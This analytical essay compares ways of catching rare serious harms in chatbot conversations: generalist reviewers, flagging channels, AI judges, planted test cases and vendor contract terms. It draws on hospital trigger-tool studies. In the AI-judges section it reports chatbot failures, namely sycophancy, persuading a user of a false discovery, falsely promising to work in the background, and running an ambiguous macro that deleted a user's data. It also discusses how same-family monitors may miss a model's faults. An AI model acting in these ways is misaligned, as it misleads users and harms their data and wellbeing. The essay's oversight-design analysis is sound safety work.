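*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm to the same patients. The 795 records came from three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found four harmful events. A computer check of the codes hospitals assign when patients leave found 35, and trained staff who reviewed the records found 354.

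These staff had guidance on what to look for. The Global Trigger Tool lists clues, called triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When reviewers find one, they look more closely at whether treatment harmed the patient, and a doctor has to confirm their conclusion. In a chat, a trigger might be a private person's full name or a sudden change in the user's mood. The study is therefore better evidence for having a second reader whose job is to look for harm than for giving that reader no guidance.

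The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had some connection with the institute. The gap is too large for the funding and these connections to explain much of it, and other studies have found similar gaps. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues, in which voluntary reports captured about 4% as many events as trigger-based reviews.

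Classen and colleagues don't say how much time their review took, but the rules of the method allow an estimate. Two reviewers read each record separately, for at most 20 minutes each. For 795 records, that is at most 530 hours, or about an hour and a half per harmful event, plus the doctors' time. The time per event was low mainly because harm was so common, affecting a third of the patients.

Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, recommend that hospitals use a team of at least three people and review a random sample of 20 records a month. They see little benefit in reading more than 40. A sample that small misses nearly all the harm in a large hospital, but over time it can show whether harm is becoming more or less frequent. The tool also excludes harm that results from a failure to treat. Griffin and Resar note that reviewers who find such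 a failure can refer it to others, so even this broad review needs a flagging channel.

*Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) gives some idea of how open the question should be. In this Swedish study, two teams reviewed the same 350 admissions to an orthopaedic department. One team's nurse read each record through using 18 broad criteria. The other team's nurse looked for 53 mostly narrow triggers and read only the passages around them. Doctors in each team then judged what the nurse had found. Of the 160 harmful events the study identified, the team with broad criteria had found 151 and the team with narrow triggers 99 before they saw each other's results.

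The broad reading was also faster: the nurse took a median of three minutes per record, compared with eight for the other team. But she knew orthopaedics and the hospital's record system, whereas the other team came from different specialities and had to learn the system. Familiarity could explain much of the difference in speed and accuracy. A company that set up a generalist tier should therefore choose people who know the chatbot and its users well, because newcomers with an open question might do worse than experienced raters with a form.

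One of the 18 criteria was a catch-all, "any other undesirable outcome". The broad team found 87 matches for it, of which only eight were related to a harmful event. For the criterion about injuries that patients suffered in hospital, 83 of 132 matches were related to one. The completely open question therefore produced a much higher share of false alarms, though it still identified a few events.

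A generalist tier improves how well reviewers notice problems and decide whether to report them, because finding trouble is their job and they have no other work to fall behind on when they write a report. This helps only with the conversations in the tier's sample, and someone still has to act on the reports. The designers who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release had a similarly open-ended task, although they weren't reading users' conversations. They noticed that something was off, and the company released the update anyway.

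### One serious case in 10,000

Harm is much rarer in chats than in hospital records, and this changes the comparison between the two fixes. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains something serious outside the reviewers' remit. The company's specialists, who all have narrow tasks, read 100,000 transcripts a day between them. They read ten serious cases a day and report 3% of these, or about one case every three days.

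The company could hire generalists to read another 1,000 transcripts a day, and they would come across one serious case every ten days. Or it could open a flagging channel that raises the share of serious cases that specialists report to 15%, which would increase reported cases from 0.3 to 1.5 a day. But if the specialists also report 0.5% of harmless transcripts by mistake, the channel will produce about 500 false reports a day. The table uses estimates of five minutes for a generalist to read each transcript, ten minutes to write a report, and ten minutes to check one.

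| | Generalist tier | Flagging channel |
|---|---|---|
| Extra serious cases found per day | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Extra staff time per day | 83 hours | 167 hours |
| Staff time per extra case | about 830 hours | about 140 hours |

On these invented figures, flagging finds a serious case with a sixth of the labour. It would still take less labour as long as it raised the share reported from 3% to more than 5%. The comparison also favours the generalists, because it assumes that they never miss anything. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers added to their normal workload, even though they saw far more cancers than these readers would see threats.

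The people who check the reports would have a similar problem, because only about one report in 330 would be serious. Someone who checked 48 a day would see a serious one roughly every seven working days, and could easily start dismissing everything. If better examples and feedback cut the false-report rate to 0.1%, one report in 68 would be serious, and the same person would see one every day or two. The company might therefore gain more from improving reports than from asking for more of them.

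Generalists are more useful for common problems that nobody has listed. If the chatbot did something harmful in one conversation in 200, they would see five examples a day, which is enough. A flagging channel might instead receive hundreds of reports a day about the same fault. The serious cases generalists found would also help the company estimate how many its specialists had passed over. The estimate would be rough because generalists would find about 25 such cases in 250 working days, and chance alone could easily make that 17 or 35.

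### AI judges for unlisted problems

Software can read far more conversations than any generalist team. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its own reasoning models to judge past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI includes only chats from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.

A judge looks for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged, then considers whether ChatGPT might have caused this. The judge is not given a list of faults to look for. It quotes the evidence, explains what went wrong and rates the severity from 0 to 7. The models then group similar cases so that researchers can see patterns.

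They found various problems. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake, and insisted there had been no recent one nearby. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. A third ran a spreadsheet macro that deleted all their data, because ChatGPT hadn't asked what an ambiguous request meant. Few rating forms would have had a box for any of these problems, and the last became apparent only when the user complained.

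Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. This makes mood a useful place to start but a poor filter. If s is the share of conversations in which mood worsens, those conversations contain

2s / (1 + s)

of all violations. With s at 5%, that is less than 10%, so a search limited to unhappy users would never reach the other 90%.

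It would also tend to miss the two problems that embarrassed OpenAI most in 2025. People liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a man whom ChatGPT is persuading that he has made a world-changing discovery may sound happier with every message until he learns it isn't true. OpenAI could also have judges read a random sample or start from sudden elation, but only if someone thought to include these. The choice of starting point limits what judges can report, much as a form limits what a rater can.

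The judges assess what ChatGPT did, so they might open the conversation with the man who threatens his former wife and find nothing wrong with the friendly message ChatGPT drafted. In a similar example from Sheahan, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge opened the conversation only because the messages about the user's own distress looked like a worsening mood, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". Deliberate deception by a user would fall under OpenAI's usage policies, which other staff enforce.

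People still have to check whether the judges are right. OpenAI built a test set from real conversations and testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and human experts labelled how serious each problem was. GPT-5's ratings agreed with the experts' better than those of two older models, o3 and o1, with fewer false alarms and fewer misses. More capable models have appeared since, so current judges are probably better. But problems were more common in the test set than in normal traffic, and false alarms outnumber real cases much more easily when problems are rare.

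Suppose a judge catches 90% of serious cases and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations with 100 serious cases, it would find 90 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, people could check all of these in about 180 hours, or two hours per serious case found. The flagging channel in the earlier example took 140 hours per case. Even a much less accurate judge would take less human time than either human option, as long as it can recognise the problem.

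AI judges therefore offer the largest improvement in noticing problems, and what they report doesn't depend on targets or contracts. They are also the only one of these fixes with published results from millions of chatbot conversations. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient-safety organisation in Massachusetts, has proposed a similar approach for hospitals, a pilot of software that searches electronic records for harm in near real time. OpenAI's judges, as Sheahan describes them, review old conversations, so they can help improve the next model but can't help someone in immediate danger. Staff also have to decide which of the patterns justify changing a model that people like.

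Human reviewers would still be useful for checking the AI judges. A judge built from the same family of models as the chatbot may rate some of the chatbot's faults as good behaviour, and those faults would never appear in the results. A few generalists reading a random sample could find such faults if they were common enough.

### Planted test items

To tell whether any of these changes has worked, a company needs to know how many serious cases reviewers miss. One way to estimate this is to plant test items, which are known problem cases that the company adds to a queue unannounced to see whether the reviewer reports them.

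Airports use this method for baggage screening. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. Supervisors can then measure how often each screener finds these items, and screeners get practice spotting threats they may never see in a real bag. Evans and colleagues similarly slipped mammograms with cancer into radiologists' normal work, though for research and without immediate feedback.

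Buyers of labelled data often mix in items with known answers to check raters' accuracy. Those items usually test only the assigned task, so a rater can get every one right and still pass over a threat. To test whether raters flag problems outside that task, a buyer could put a threat in a conversation they have to score for style.

At 32 conversations a day, a rater would meet a one-in-10,000 case about once every 15 months. If a company sent each of its 500 raters one planted case in a month and 100 of them reported it, the true reporting rate would probably lie between 17% and 24%. That is precise enough to show whether a new reporting channel or a change in pay had made a substantial difference.

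The company could also learn why the other 400 raters didn't report a threat by asking them afterwards which of two threats their conversation had contained. If they answered correctly much more often than chance, they would need a better way to report. If they were only guessing, more time per item might help, but a new reporting channel wouldn't.

Planted cases can improve noticing as well as measure it, especially when reviewers get feedback quickly. But the targets that helped in Wolfe's experiments came in bursts, far more often than one a month, so a monthly planted case might have little training effect. Reviewers who know about the tests may also stay more alert, since any strange conversation could be a test.

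The method tests reviewers only on dangers the company has already thought of, so they might get good at spotting death threats and still miss a new kind of manipulation by the chatbot. They might also recognise the test cases by their style. The company could reduce this problem by varying the cases and basing them on real conversations, with the details changed.

The people who receive reports must be able to identify a planted case before anyone contacts the police. Reviewers should know in general that tests occur, and the cases shouldn't be more graphic than necessary. If vendors punished reviewers for missing planted cases, the tests would become another performance target, and reviewers might report every raised voice to be safe.

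Planted cases could also test the people who receive reports. A manager could submit a realistic report through the ordinary channel and record how long someone takes to read it and decide what to do. The company would then not have to wait for a real emergency to learn whether the last step of the reporting process works.

### Paid time, no penalties and a direct line

An AI company's contract with a vendor could remove several of the reasons reviewers stay silent. The company could pay for the time reviewers spend on reports, forbid the vendor to penalise them for reports that turn out to be wrong, and let them write directly to its safety team. These contracts are seldom public, so some may already contain such terms.

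Together, these terms would change the reviewer's calculation in the contract-theory example, where dropping the penalty had a larger effect than paying for the time. They would mainly affect reporting, though they might also help her decide in doubtful cases, since she would no longer have to be nearly certain. They wouldn't help her notice anything unless the client also gave her more time to read.

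Paid time can be expensive when serious cases are rare. In the example with 100,000 transcripts a day, reviewers spend 83 hours writing about 500 reports, and specialists spend another 83 hours checking them. If reviewers cost $20 an hour and specialists $60, the client pays about $6,700 a day for 1.2 extra serious cases, or roughly $5,600 per case. With a false-report rate of 0.1%, the cost per case falls to about $1,100. Most serious cases wouldn't have ended in a killing, though a client might reasonably pay either amount to prevent one.

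The FAA waives penalties for people who report unintentional violations, but not deliberate ones. To drop penalties without inviting abuse, a contract could similarly protect every report made in good faith, even if mistaken, and let the vendor act only against reviewers who file reports to avoid work. The client should decide which reports were made in good faith, because a vendor that loses money on reports has a reason to claim they weren't. Leaving reported items out of the accuracy score would be even simpler and would cost almost nothing.

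With a direct line to the client, a report no longer depends on a team leader who thinks the form is only about style. The line also lets the client hear about problems at the vendor, which some vendors may dislike. Vendors could receive a count of the reports, without the reviewers' names, to plan staffing and bill for the time. The contract should also state that writing to the client's safety team does not break the reviewer's confidentiality agreement. She is more likely to rely on one plain sentence in her instructions than on any protection a statute gives her.

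Most of these terms bind the vendor, but a contract could also require the client, the AI company, to read urgent reports within a few hours, answer every report within a week, and publish how many it received and acted on. Of all the possible terms, these come closest to improving the last step, but a vendor is least able to demand them because the client can hire another vendor.
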